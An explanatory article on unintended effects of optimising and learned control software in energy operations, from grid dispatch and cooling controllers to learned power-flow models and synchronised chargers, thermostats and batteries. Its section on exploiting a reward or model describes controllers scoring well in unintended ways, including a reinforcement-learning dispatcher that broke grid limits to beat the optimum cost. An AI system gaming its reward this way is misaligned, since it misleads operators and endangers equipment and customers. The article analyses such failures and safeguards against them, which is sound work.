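# Unintended effects of AI optimisation in power, gas and oil operations

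## How optimising software is used in energy operations

Optimising software chooses the available action that scores best on a stated objective within stated limits. In energy operations, the objective is usually to minimise cost. The limits, or constraints, include the capacity of a power line and the lowest pressure at which a gas customer can still run its burners. Grid operators have used such programs, called optimisers, to schedule power plants for decades. More recently, some optimisers have begun to learn from data, and many now run outside the control room, in batteries, heating systems, car chargers and trading desks. They can cut costs and still cause unintended effects, such as new peaks in demand, sudden swings in power or thinner safety margins. These effects depend as much on the physics and market rules around the software as on the software itself.

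### Power, gas and oil

The wires of a power grid store almost no energy. Generators therefore have to feed in what consumers take out, plus losses, at every moment, and the body that keeps the two equal is the grid operator. A mismatch shows in the frequency, the number of times per second that the alternating current completes its cycle: 50 in Europe, 60 in North America. Conventional power stations contain heavy rotors that turn in step with that cycle. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes out of their rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. With too much supply they speed up. In the first moments the change follows roughly

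df/dt ≈ f₀ × (P_supply − P_demand) / (2 × H × S)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, S the combined rating of the rotating machines, and H the number of seconds for which their stored rotation could supply that rating. Take a 50 Hz system with 100 GW of machines and an H of 5 seconds. If a 1 GW plant trips, the frequency starts to fall by 0.05 Hz per second, and a single second of that uses up the margin within which continental European operators normally keep it.

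The grid operator stops the fall in frequency with reserves, which are generation, storage or demand it can call on to correct an imbalance. The fastest reserves respond automatically to frequency within seconds, and slower ones take over within minutes. Reserves cost money even when idle, because a plant on standby has to leave capacity unsold. Software that minimises cost therefore tends to keep reserves small unless a constraint sets a minimum.

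Operators and markets decide in advance which plants run. The simplest form of this problem, called dispatch, is to minimise Σ cᵢpᵢ, where cᵢ is each plant's cost per megawatt-hour and pᵢ is its output, subject to Σ pᵢ = D (total output equals demand) and to each plant's maximum output. Suppose a region has 300 MW of wind at almost no running cost, a 400 MW gas plant at €60 per megawatt-hour and an older one at €90. If demand is 600 MW, the wind and 300 MW from the first gas plant meet it, and the price is €60. At 750 MW the older plant has to start, and the price for everybody becomes €90. Real dispatch adds line limits, start-up costs and limits on how fast a plant can change its output, but the price still rises in steps, so a small change in demand near a step can change the price a lot.

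In Europe, the cost of correcting schedule errors falls on balance responsible parties, companies that must match their electricity schedules and pay or earn money for deviations. Deviations are settled at the imbalance price, which usually applies to a quarter of an hour. A wind company that scheduled 25 MWh for the quarter and delivers 22 owes 3 MWh times the imbalance price, or €600 at €200 per megawatt-hour. Where surpluses and shortfalls settle at the same price, a company with 3 MWh too much in that quarter receives €600. Companies can therefore lose money through poor forecasts and earn it by helping to balance the system. Some deviate from schedule on purpose for this reason, a practice known as passive balancing.

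Gas networks can tolerate hours of mismatch between supply and demand because the pipes store gas. Compressor stations move the gas at a few tens of kilometres per hour. Pressure rises when more gas enters the pipes than leaves, and falls when customers draw more than enters. Engineers call the gas stored this way linepack. The amounts are useful but not large. A pipe 100 km long and 1 m across has a volume of about 78,500 cubic metres, and a 5 bar drop in its average pressure releases about 390,000 cubic metres of gas at normal pressure, or about 4 GWh of energy. That would run a 400 MW gas-fired power station for five to six hours. After that, the pressure at the far end may be too low for the turbines, and refilling the pipe takes hours.

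Oil field operators work with slower and patchier data. The wells produce a mixture of oil, gas and water. Each day the operating team decides how far to open the valve on each well, how fast to run the pumps or how much gas to inject to lift the oil, and how much water to inject underground to maintain pressure. The wells share separators and compressors, so once one of these reaches capacity, increasing flow from one well requires reducing it from another. An optimiser is well suited to balancing flows within these limits. But staff often measure a single well's flow only at intervals, by sending it through a test separator, and estimate it in between. Daily data also give little indication of how the reservoir will behave over years, and producing from a well too fast can draw in water and leave oil behind.

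### Forecasting, optimisation and control

*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, sorts the technical uses of AI on the grid into detection, prediction, and optimisation and control. Detection finds faults or unusual patterns in sensor readings. Prediction, or forecasting, estimates a quantity such as tomorrow's demand, typically with a model that engineers have fitted to past weather and consumption. A forecast does not operate equipment, so its errors cause harm through the decisions based on it, for instance when an operator holds too little reserve for the evening.

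Optimisation makes that decision, and it doesn't require learning. Ordinary mathematical programming solves the dispatch problem above. Engineers often use learning to save time, training a neural network to imitate the results of a slow power-flow calculation. In some designs described by Stewart and colleagues, the network proposes an action, which a conventional physics check then accepts or rejects.

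In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It maximises an expected total, E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Engineers define the reward and usually supply a simulator for practice, but the software learns its own rule for acting, so a flaw in the reward or the simulator can end up in its behaviour. Researchers have studied the method for battery dispatch, network switching and the automatic control of generation. Stewart and colleagues warn that a badly trained system could break grid limits, and that safe training depends on good models of the grid, which utilities often lack.

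The method software uses to reach an answer does not determine who acts on it. An advisory system recommends an action, which a person then takes or refuses. In closed-loop control, software acts on equipment directly, without a person approving each action. A learned forecast may feed a conventional optimiser that runs in a closed loop, while a reinforcement-learning system may only suggest actions. The term "AI-controlled" can loosely describe both systems, so it does not specify which method the software uses or whether a person approves each action.

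### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

The documented uses at grid operators are mostly forecasts and assistants. ERCOT manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two machine-learning forecasting tools in use, one for the charge left in the state's batteries and one for large flexible loads. Both update hourly and forecast the next two hours in five-minute steps, and they also forecast a day and a week ahead. Staff use them to analyse the market, and neither tool dispatches generators. A third tool, for detecting wrong market prices, was still in development. The existing rule-based check was so slow that some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. The paper lists real-time optimisation only as a potential use. ERCOT thinks machine learning might speed up a security calculation that now needs so much computation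 that staff have to limit the scope of their studies.

The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of that state's grid, is piloting an assistant called Genie. According to Stewart and colleagues, it reads outage reports, matches them with weather and system data, and summarises the result for the people who schedule outages, so its role is advisory. Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, is working with Hitachi and NVIDIA on software to shorten the studies that new power plants need before they connect. These studies take 18 to 27 months, and the operator hopes to cut that by up to 80%. The software is for planning, which is further from live operation than outage scheduling, and applicants can still choose the conventional study.

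Closed loops are harder to find. Stewart and colleagues write that the industry approaches fully autonomous grid optimisation cautiously, and they cite the utility Entergy Louisiana as a success. Its software uses smart-meter data to predict which local transformers are close to failure, then reconfigures the network or sends out crews. This reportedly prevented 536 outages and avoided more than 48,000 outage minutes, though the laboratory's report takes these figures from another source. Sending a crew to replace a transformer is not a closed loop, and the report does not separate the switching ordered by a learned model from the switching that ordinary automation would have done anyway.

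The German utility Stadtwerk am See and its research partners built prototype AI controllers for the low-voltage grid and tested them in simulation on data from an industrial estate, according to NS Energy's *DSOs Turn to AI for Grid Stability*. The utility had earlier tried algorithms without AI for much the same purpose. Both approaches need measurements, but in many parts of Germany the local operator knows very little about the state of individual lines.

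Bidding software and customer devices may cause more side effects than any control-room assistant, because their output reaches the market or the grid. Stewart and colleagues list Fluence's Mosaic and Dexter Energy as commercial products for trading and bidding, and Kraken's tools for managing customers' devices at times of peak demand. They do not record how much each product does without approval.

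Public information about oil and gas is vaguer. In *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*, the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, lists reservoir simulation, remote operations, predictive maintenance and leak detection among the sector's uses. It names no field or pipeline and doesn't say how autonomous the systems are. Remote operation could mean an engineer working from a distant screen or a program adjusting valves unattended, and the two carry very different risks.

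Adoption has been gradual overall. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, surveyed 109 participants in 26 countries in late 2022 and early 2023 for *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*. Its working group then chose five use cases for their maturity and interest, including renewable forecasting, alarm handling and congestion management, and framed them around a human operator's workflow. The emphasis has changed little in the three years since. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) again puts demand forecasting and maintenance priorities first, and reports that outputs nobody can audit hold back wider use. Santee Cooper, a utility in South Carolina, has partnered with Google on forecasting (Utility Dive, *AI in the Power Sector*). Funding is now going to tools closer to live operation, including through the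 US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which supports AI to manage grid operations and help operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). Regulators have also begun to examine utilities' use of AI, with an audit in New York (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*).

### Expected gains

The largest estimates of AI's benefits come from scenarios. The IEA estimates that AI could save up to $110 billion a year by 2035 in the operation and maintenance of power plants, and free up to 175 GW of extra capacity on existing transmission lines. Both figures depend on known applications spreading widely and many of today's barriers falling away, so they are not forecasts. In its 2026 work, the agency estimates that existing applications could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of global final consumption,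 but calls deployment slow and fragmented, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

RAND, a US research organisation, compared applications of AI by modelling one bitterly cold week in Europe, when heating demand strained the grid. In the model, load reduction, in which AI runs the heating and cooling of commercial and industrial buildings more efficiently, cut average costs by around 10% and more than doubled energy reserves. Load shifting, which moves consumption to cheaper hours, barely changed prices, but it improved reserves and prevented sharp fluctuations in demand. Automatic control of wind turbines had almost no effect on costs.

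Most of the savings therefore came from using less energy, with much less coming from shifting use. These results cover only one hard week, and the applications could rank differently in a mild one. The full study, *The use of AI for improving energy security* (van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues, 2024), found no evidence that applications on the grid's side of the customer's meter were effective, but noted that its method might be the reason. It also found that combining applications did not necessarily improve energy security across the board, which is a reason for caution when adding up savings from individual cases.

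### Unintended effects and the evidence for them

An unintended effect of optimising software is one that results from the software working as built but was not part of its purpose. For example, a controller might delay a building's heating until electricity is cheap. If a thousand such controllers work correctly but switch on in the same minute and overload the local transformer, the overload is an unintended effect. Repairing the software or securing it against intruders would not prevent it. By contrast, a crash that leaves the radiators cold is a breakdown, and an intruder feeding the controller a false price is an attack. The risk table in Stewart and colleagues makes a similar distinction. It lists attacks on models as cybersecurity risks, and synchronised responses that destabilise frequency or voltage as operational risks.

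An effect can be unintended even if someone foresaw it. An engineer may have predicted the overload years earlier, but causing it was still not part of the controller's purpose. Unintended effects are also harder to distinguish from malfunctions than the example suggests. RAND warns that a model may make erratic decisions in a natural disaster that its training data barely cover. Such a model is running as built, in conditions its builders left out, so its errors count as unintended effects even if the operator on duty would call them a malfunction.

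Evidence for these effects falls into three grades. The first and strongest is an effect observed in real operation with a learning system. The second is an effect observed with simpler automation, such as timers, fixed thresholds or conventional optimisers. Second-grade evidence can be stronger than it seems, because a thousand timers following one tariff are subject to the same incentive as a thousand learned controllers following it. However, it does not show whether learning would weaken or strengthen the effect. A case cannot count as first-grade evidence if nobody has disclosed what kind of software was running.

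The third grade of evidence is simulation, which shows that an effect follows from a set of assumptions. It includes both RAND's model, in which a grid's performance slipped as more operators adopted AI, and the 10% saving from the cold week. Simulated harms and simulated benefits deserve the same degree of trust.

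## Objectives and training data that leave something out

Engineers write an optimiser's task as

minimise c(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0

where x stands for the decisions, such as each plant's output, c(x) is the objective and every entry of g(x) is a constraint. For a line that can carry 100 MW, the entry is the planned flow minus 100. Suppose the decisions also cause some harm h(x), such as wear on a pump, which appears in neither c nor g. The optimiser ranks actions by c and rejects them by g, so h has no influence on the choice. An action that saves €1 and does €1,000 of damage beats one that does neither. As far as the calculation goes, the damage is free.

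Leaving a harm out of the objective matters when saving money conflicts with avoiding that harm, and a good optimiser will find more of these cases than a crude one. Where the two goals align, the omission need not make the harm worse. Burning less gas, for example, cuts both the fuel bill and emissions, even if the objective doesn't include emissions.

Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates*, estimated the cost of one such omission by simulating a two-storey house in Indiana over a 90-day heating season. A controller ran the heating on the lower floor only and minimised only that floor's bill, while a thermostat held the upper floor at 21°C. The controller used model predictive control, which repeatedly uses a model of the building to optimise heating over the coming hours, and it did not learn. With a heat pump and a time-of-use tariff,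 the lower floor's bill fell from $350 to $247, but the upper floor's bill rose from $731 to $771 because heat flowed down into the cooler rooms. The whole house therefore saved $62, compared with the $103 saved on the lower floor.

The cost that the controller left out is

E = α ∫ a(t) [T(t) − T′(t)] dt

where α measures how easily heat passes between the floors, a(t) is the price of heat, and the bracket is how much colder the controller keeps the lower floor than the thermostat would have. In an earlier paper, Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, proved a general version of this formula. At steady prices, a room with no outside walls saves nothing at all, since its neighbours supply every unit of heat it appears to save. They also went through 80 papers on field trials in commercial buildings. In 46 of them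 the researchers had controlled only part of the building, and none of the 46 explicitly accounted for heat from the neighbouring rooms. Some published savings are probably too high for this reason, though the count doesn't show by how much.

### Running at the limit

Optimisers tend to push equipment to its limits. Suppose the two gas plants from the dispatch example, with costs of €60 and €90 per megawatt-hour, serve the same customers, and the cheaper plant reaches them through a 100 MW line. Each extra megawatt sent over the line, from the first to the hundredth, saves €30 an hour, so the optimiser loads the line to its full 100 MW.

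People often stop short of a written limit. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) report in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* that control-room staff typically evaluate risk without risk-assessment tools. Some safety margins may therefore exist only as habits. A dispatcher who has seen many bad forecasts might keep the line near 85 MW when the written limit is 100 MW, though no rule requires it. If engineers give an optimiser only the written limit, g omits the habit and the margin disappears.

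The size of the loss depends on the forecast error. Suppose the actual flow equals the planned flow plus a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 5 MW. The chance of an overload is then 1 − Φ((100 − plan)/5), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Planned flow | Chance of overload | Saving compared with 85 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 85 MW | 0.1% | none |
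| 88 MW | 0.8% | €90 an hour |
| 92 MW | 5% | €210 an hour |
| 95 MW | 16% | €300 an hour |
| 99 MW | 42% | €420 an hour |

The savings rise steadily, but the risk rises at an increasing rate. Going from 85 to 88 MW saves €90 an hour and adds less than one percentage point of risk, while going from 95 to 99 MW saves €120 an hour and adds 26 points. The savings also appear in the accounts immediately, whereas a small overload often does no immediate damage because a conductor takes time to heat up. An operator could therefore collect the savings for months before discovering why the margin was needed.

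### Learned cooling control

The best-documented learned controllers of energy use run cooling equipment. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes one that DeepMind and Google built and tested with the equipment company Trane. It ran chiller plants, which cool water for large buildings. Every five minutes, the software took in 50 measurements and generated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings. For each combination, ten neural networks predicted energy use and 24 measured quantities that had to stay within limits. The software discarded combinations that broke a limit or seemed likely to, and usually chose the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. About 5% of the time, it tried a promising but uncertain combination to learn.

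The learned controller's reward was minus the energy used. It alternated days with Trane's rule-based controller for three months at each of two sites. It used about 9% less energy on a university campus and 13% less in a mixed-use commercial building, and it stayed within the limits about as often as the rule-based controller. Once a person switched it on, it ran in a closed loop. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the evidence as two live experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout.

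Because energy use was the whole objective, every other requirement had to be written as a constraint, and this was hard to do. The building managers could recognise an unacceptable situation when they saw it, but they had never needed to list every such situation in advance. The team ended up with 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on the measurements. Some of them conflicted, at times leaving no permitted action.

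One of the improvements that Luo and colleagues report also removed an accidental margin. The supply water had an upper limit of 45°F. A chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor used to check that limit, so a chiller set to 45°F delivered water at 43°F by the second sensor. The learned controller compensated by setting the chiller to 47°F, which brought the water to exactly 45°F. This respected the constraint and suited the objective, but it used up the two degrees of slack that the miscalibration had provided. If technicians then recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting would give 47°F water until the software adjusted. Luo and colleagues record such a jump after a recalibration, though they don't link it to any harm.

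A smoother objective can preserve some margin. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller on past operating data and ran it for 2,000 hours in a commercial data centre in China, again in a closed loop. Its reward subtracts terms for fan speed and valve opening, and for each temperature sensor it also subtracts a multiple of

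ln(1 + exp(T − T_max))

This penalty starts to grow before the temperature T reaches the limit. It is 0.13 two degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 two degrees above it. The controller cut the cooling units' energy use relative to the servers' by 14% to 21% without breaking a temperature limit, and the air supplied to the servers stayed well below the threshold.

An objective can also include a harm but give it too little weight. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) tested two controllers for a month each in an occupied house. Reinforcement learning saved 20.9% of the heat pump's energy and model predictive control saved 18.1%, with wide and overlapping confidence intervals. The reinforcement learning controller's objective included departures from the desired temperature,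 but the controller kept the house cooler and the occupants reported discomfort three times. Model predictive control kept comfort acceptable. Some of reinforcement learning's apparent advantage may have come from keeping the rooms colder.

### Wear on equipment

Starting and stopping a chiller wears it out, but the energy meter does not record that wear. Luo and colleagues therefore added a rule that a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours. The learned model predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so its predictions could not show whether one fewer chiller would be enough for two hours, and hand-written rules set the number of chillers instead. The plant also had to share running time among its chillers over several weeks, and the team kept the starting order outside the software's control.

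The data-centre reward has no term for wear. In a two-day comparison, the learned controller adjusted the fan speeds continually, whereas several fans under the conventional controller ran at nearly constant speed for long periods. But the learned controller ran the fans slower on average, and the conventional one made a short burst of violent adjustments. The learned controller could have caused more wear or less, and the energy results cannot show which.

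Rewards used in research often leave out more. *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control* (2023) trains agents in a simulated building with penalties for electricity use and discomfort. The discomfort penalty applies only when people are present and a standard formula predicts that more than 20% of them would be dissatisfied. The reward therefore includes no penalty for making 19% of the occupants uncomfortable, for any temperature at night, or for any number of compressor starts.

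In an oil field, a cost left out of the objective can be larger than the gain. In an invented example, replacing a well's pump costs $300,000 and the pump normally lasts three years, which works out at $274 a day. Running it faster brings in another $200 a day in oil, after paying for the electricity, but halves its life. The pump now costs $548 a day, so the owner is $74 a day worse off. An optimiser whose objective contains only oil revenue and electricity will still choose the higher speed, and the monthly report will show a success. Real pump lives vary a great deal, and nobody can price wear accurately without knowing how speed affects the life of the particular pump.

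Boilers pose a similar problem, since settings that burn fuel more efficiently can also overheat or corrode the tubes. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists DeepThermal as a deployment case. This system was trained to control combustion in thermal power units using only past operating data. Its mathematical form lets engineers add explicit limits to protect the tubes. But damage that takes years to appear leaves little trace in the operating data, so software cannot learn to avoid it from those data alone.

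### Exploiting a reward or a model

Reward exploitation means scoring well in a way that the designers did not intend. An optimiser can do this simply by selecting the best-looking option from many. Suppose 100,000 settings are equally good, and a model's estimate of each contains an independent random error. The best-looking setting will on average appear about 4.4 standard deviations better than it is. Real errors are not independent, so the effect is smaller, but the search still favours settings whose estimates are too high. Luo and colleagues therefore compared their ten networks and, except in exploratory moves, marked down any setting on which the networks disagreed.

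Clear cases of exploitation in working buildings are hard to find in the literature. The nearest are trials that cover only part of a building, where a controller can raise its measured savings by drawing heat from adjoining spaces. Zhan and colleagues observed a related failure on a physical testbed with 22 servers, where two competing learning methods used little energy but repeatedly let the air exceed the temperature limit.

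A more striking example comes from power dispatch, though only from a benchmark. In *ML-OPF-Bench*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a reinforcement-learning dispatcher with a reward that combined cost and penalties for broken limits. On a small test network, its solutions cost 24.5% less than the optimum. No valid dispatch can cost less than the optimum, so the solutions must have broken limits. Either the penalties were too weak or the training had failed. The method does not always break them this badly. On a larger network, its violations were much smaller and its cost was within 0.03% of the optimum.

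A simulator can overstate an agent's performance even when the agent exploits no flaw in it. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), simplified assumptions about occupancy or load inflate simulated performance, and researchers have seen learned controllers get worse in the field as conditions changed. A simple simulator can still be good enough. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes an agent that learned on a simplified thermal model and then ran a real building's cooling for two months. It controlled the temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy.

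### Conditions missing from the training data

A learned model also depends on the conditions during data collection. Distribution shift occurs when current conditions differ from those. Weather, new equipment or a drifting sensor can cause it, and sometimes the model's own forecast does, if customers respond to it.

Extreme weather is a particular problem because training usually minimises the average error, which rare events barely affect. If a demand model is wrong by 5% on 3,649 days of a ten-year record and by 50% on the one exceptionally cold day, its average error is 5.01%. Engineers comparing models by average error would hardly notice the failure on the cold day. Yet on that day spare plants are already running, small increases in demand raise the price sharply, and a shortfall can mean cutting off customers.

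Heat pumps become less efficient in the cold. In Khabbazi and Kircher's simulated winter, the outdoor temperature fell to −22.9°C. Over the season, the heat pump's output ranged from 3.83 units of heat per unit of electricity down to 1.29, so the same amount of heat could take about three times as much electricity. Training data from mild winters contains no examples of a house needing more heat while its heat pump uses more electricity to produce each unit.

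A long record does not help train a controller if the settings in it rarely change. Luo and colleagues had almost a year of data from the old rule-based controller, which had kept many settings constant. Networks trained on this data predicted energy use well from weather and load, but their predictions did not respond to the settings they were supposed to choose. The usual accuracy score did not reveal the problem. The team found it by changing one setting at a time and checking the predictions against several dozen relationships that cooling engineers knew to be true. They then cut the number of inputs, and eventually trained only on data from days when the learned controller was running, even though the old controller's records were about ten times as large.

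### Learned power-flow models

The same problem is more dangerous for grid operators when a neural network replaces a physical calculation. Optimal power flow adds the grid's physics to the dispatch problem, through equations for how power spreads through the lines and limits on line flows and voltages. The full version, AC optimal power flow, is nonlinear and slow to solve. A trained network produces a solution in milliseconds, but nothing forces that solution to satisfy the equations or limits.

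Liu and colleagues compared a wide range of such methods. On a test grid with 118 nodes, a plain neural network predicted generator outputs with an average error of 0.3% under familiar conditions. The same network's error rose to 87% on a heavily loaded, congested version of the grid. Part of that increase arose because the congested case also changed the operating limits, which the network was not given. When the researchers only doubled the spread of the loads and kept the old limits, typical errors grew by a factor of two or three. But operators do change limits, for instance when a line is out of service, and they most need a correct answer during congested hours.

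Penalising broken limits during training did not help in the congested case, because the penalties were based on the old limits. The neural networks trained this way had violations about as large as the plain network's. A near-optimal cost did not show that a solution stayed within the limits either. On a 300-node grid, using a simplified linear version of the problem, ordinary linear regression came within 0.003% of the optimal cost and still broke the grid's limits. Generating too much at one plant and too little at another can overload the line between them without changing the total cost.

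Keeping each generator within its limits is much easier for a learned model than balancing power across the network. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026) found a median active-power imbalance of 21.1 per unit in one type of network, which augmented training data reduced to 13.2. A unit in such test systems is usually 100 MW, so even the lower figure would be more than 1,000 MW. Another model, LUMINA, kept generators within their limits to about a ten-millionth of a unit. A designer can force each generator's output into its permitted range with a simple final step, but power balance is harder to enforce because it depends on all the outputs together.

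Even with a very accurate model, an optimiser can break operating limits if it runs close to them, because a small prediction error is then enough to cross them. *Enhanced Optimal Power Flow Using a Trained Neural Network Surrogate* (2026) used two neural networks to predict voltages on a local grid with many electric cars and heat pumps. The predictions were never off by more than half a volt, but over one simulated day the schedules produced four voltage violations with one network and three with the other, mostly between 18:00 and 22:00, when the load was heaviest.

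### Safeguards and their cost

The most direct remedy is to turn the old habit of keeping a margin into an explicit constraint. An operator who accepts a 1% chance of overload can replace the 100 MW limit with 100 − 2.33σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the forecast error. For σ = 5 MW the limit becomes 88.4 MW, which gives up about €320 an hour compared with running at 99 MW. If σ is out of date, however, the margin can fail in the very conditions it was meant for. For example, if a storm doubles σ to 10 MW and nobody updates the formula, the chance of overload at 88.4 MW rises from 1% to about 12%.

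Engineers can account for wear by adding a penalty to the objective, such as a charge for every start. With a charge of €40, the software will no longer restart a chiller to save €25 of electricity. Measured savings fall, although the €25 was never a real gain. The right charge is hard to set. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get specific penalty values for exceeding limits, so they used constraints and adjusted them by hand. A fixed rule such as the two-hour minimum needs no penalty value, but it also blocks the occasional restart that would have been worth the wear.

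A safety filter discards actions before they reach the equipment. The cooling controller's filter rejected any setting whose predicted value, plus one standard deviation of the networks' disagreement, exceeded a limit. If that disagreement matched the true error and the error were normally distributed, a setting that only just passed the filter would still break the limit 16% of the time, as the line does when planned at 95 MW. A wider margin would be safer but would rule out more of the profitable settings. Luo and colleagues also found that their constraints ruled out useful actions, which the old controller was taking and the learned one would otherwise have chosen, so they relaxed the constraints. When no action passed the filter, control returned to the old system. Stewart and colleagues recommend matching such protection to the consequences of an action. They advise fallback and manual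 operation for high-consequence actions such as autonomous grid protection, and more freedom for customer energy reports.

For learned power flow, a conventional calculation can repair the neural network's answer. In the linear version of the problem, Liu and colleagues moved each answer to the nearest point that satisfied every limit. This removed the violations, even on the congested grid, because the repair step used the new limits. On the 300-node grid, repair increased the computing time from half a millisecond to 11 milliseconds and the cost from 0.02% to 0.56% above the optimum, since the nearest permitted dispatch is not necessarily the cheapest. In the full AC version, repair took about 1.6 seconds, against 18 milliseconds for the neural network alone, which removed much of the speed that justified using one. It also failed in 108 of 1,000 cases.

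Other researchers try to make the neural network itself safer. Test scores are usually averages. *LUMINA* (2026), for example, averages violations over its test cases, which can hide a rare but severe one. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, instead calculated an upper bound on the worst violation for any combination of loads within a stated range. The bounds were larger than any violation in their 5,000 test cases. When they penalised the worst case during training, the bound on violations of generators' power limits fell by at least 55% in the networks that predict generator settings, and all the networks stayed within about 4% of the optimal cost.

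Such a guarantee limits the size of a violation, but the limit may still be too high. For generator voltages, the remaining limit was as much as 0.1 per unit, or a tenth of the normal voltage, whereas operators usually allow only a few per cent either way. The calculation also covered only loads between 60% and 100% of their nominal values, so it would not apply on a cold evening when demand reached 105%.

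## Many devices following the same price, forecast or setting

Engineers size electricity networks on the assumption that customers will not all use their appliances at once. Suppose a city has 10,000 home car chargers of 7 kW, and 15% of them are running at a typical moment in the evening. Together they draw 10.5 MW. If the drivers plug in independently, this total varies little, with a standard deviation of 7 × √(10,000 × 0.15 × 0.85), or about 250 kW. Then the electricity supplier introduces a cheaper rate that begins at midnight, and every charger waits for it. Every charger works correctly and every owner pays less, but at midnight all 10,000 start at once and draw 70 MW, almost seven times the evening load.

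Chargers can cause trouble well before they all act at the same moment. If each of N devices has a standard deviation of σ and any two have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total is

σ √(N [1 + (N − 1)ρ])

With the figures above, a correlation of only 0.01 raises it from 250 kW to about 2.5 MW.

Simple timers, with no learning involved, have already produced this pattern in the field. In the EV Project, a US programme of the early 2010s (data analysed by Idaho National Laboratory), home charging in San Diego jumped at midnight because drivers had set their cars or chargers to wait for the utility's cheapest rate. Few people owned electric cars then, and the jump was too small to cause problems for the wider grid.

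### Random delays

To keep chargers in Britain from all starting at the same moment, the UK government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require each one, by default, to wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its rate. Chargers must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, in case someone needs to lengthen the default remotely. The owner can cancel the delay each time. The delay does not apply if another system has already imposed an equivalent one, or if the charger is providing a response service to the grid, which may need to be fast.

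In the example, a ten-minute delay turns the jump at midnight into a climb of 7 MW a minute. By ten past midnight all the chargers are on and the load is 70 MW. If each car charges for L hours and the starts are spread evenly over W hours, the peak is

70 MW × min(1, L/W)

A car that needs 21 kWh charges for three hours, so even a 30-minute delay does not lower the peak. The delay lowers the peak only if it is longer than the charging time.

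The slower rise still helps the grid operator. A million such chargers starting together would add 7 GW, more than twice the 3 GW of fast reserves that continental Europe's grid operators hold in total. Spread over ten minutes, the same load would rise by about 12 MW a second, which slower reserves and power stations can follow.

In December 2025 the UK government opened a consultation under its *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* on a draft of the *Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026*, which would revoke the 2021 rules. The draft would keep the ten-minute default delay and extend it to electric heating and home batteries from 31 December 2027. If an owner cancelled the delay, it would return at the next use. The government says the delay is needed because of the risk of "herding". But the delay would not operate while an outside company directly controls the device to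 provide a flexibility service, so it would not protect against a mistake by a company that controls a large fleet.

Defaults matter because few people change them. The government's *Smart Charging Process Evaluation* found that consumers were more likely to ignore off-peak settings and random delays than to override them, so both the delay and any shared starting time tend to stay in place. The 2021 rules require default charging hours to fall outside peak hours, defined as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. on weekdays. If a manufacturer sets every charger to begin at 10 p.m., its customers' cars will all be charging by 10:10 p.m., even with the random delay.

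### Thermostats and electric heating

Smart thermostats can make many homes draw more electricity at the same time, even without a price signal. Many lower the temperature at night and raise it again before people wake, which reduces the household's energy use over the whole night but increases it while the house reheats. In a hypothetical house, the walls and furniture might need 9 kWh of heat to recover from a cool night. A heat pump that delivers three units of heat per unit of electricity would draw 3 kW above its normal heating load to supply that heat in an hour.

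Lee and Zhang at Cornell University looked for this effect in data donated by owners of Ecobee thermostats. Utility Dive reports that they found an average morning peak in heating demand 40% higher than in earlier estimates, which had left out recovery from automatic night settings. The 40% comes from comparing different data sets and methods, not from a trial of the same homes with and without smart thermostats. The thermostat data come from real homes, but the effect on the grid is a projection because heat pumps are still uncommon in the region, and Zhang said the problem had not yet arrived.

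How much learning contributed is unclear. S&P Global (2022), reporting on the same study, attributes the coincidence to thermostats whose algorithms turn up the heat before people wake, but an ordinary timer could do that too. Cornell's graduate housing uses random delays to stop its heat pumps from starting together, which could overload a small local network. Delays do much less to reduce an hour of high demand across a region on a dark winter morning, because the homes still need the heat. Zhang proposes insulation, which reduces the heat that homes have to recover. It costs more than a software change but also saves energy at other hours.

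### Home batteries that follow a price

A battery can shift much more load than a thermostat, and its owner notices nothing. Han, Witthaut and colleagues (2022), in *Collective effects and synchronization of demand in real-time demand response*, simulated homes that each used 0.5 kW on average and had a battery with a simple controller. Every hour the controller compared the market price with an acceptable price,

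pₐ = k + (q − k)S

where S is the battery's charge as a fraction of its capacity, k is the acceptable price when it is empty and q the acceptable price when it is full. In one example k was 40 cents per kilowatt-hour and q was 20, so an emptier battery would buy at higher prices. Below the acceptable price, the home took its power from the grid and charged at the maximum rate. Above it, the home ran on the battery for as long as the charge lasted. The controller made no forecasts and did not learn.

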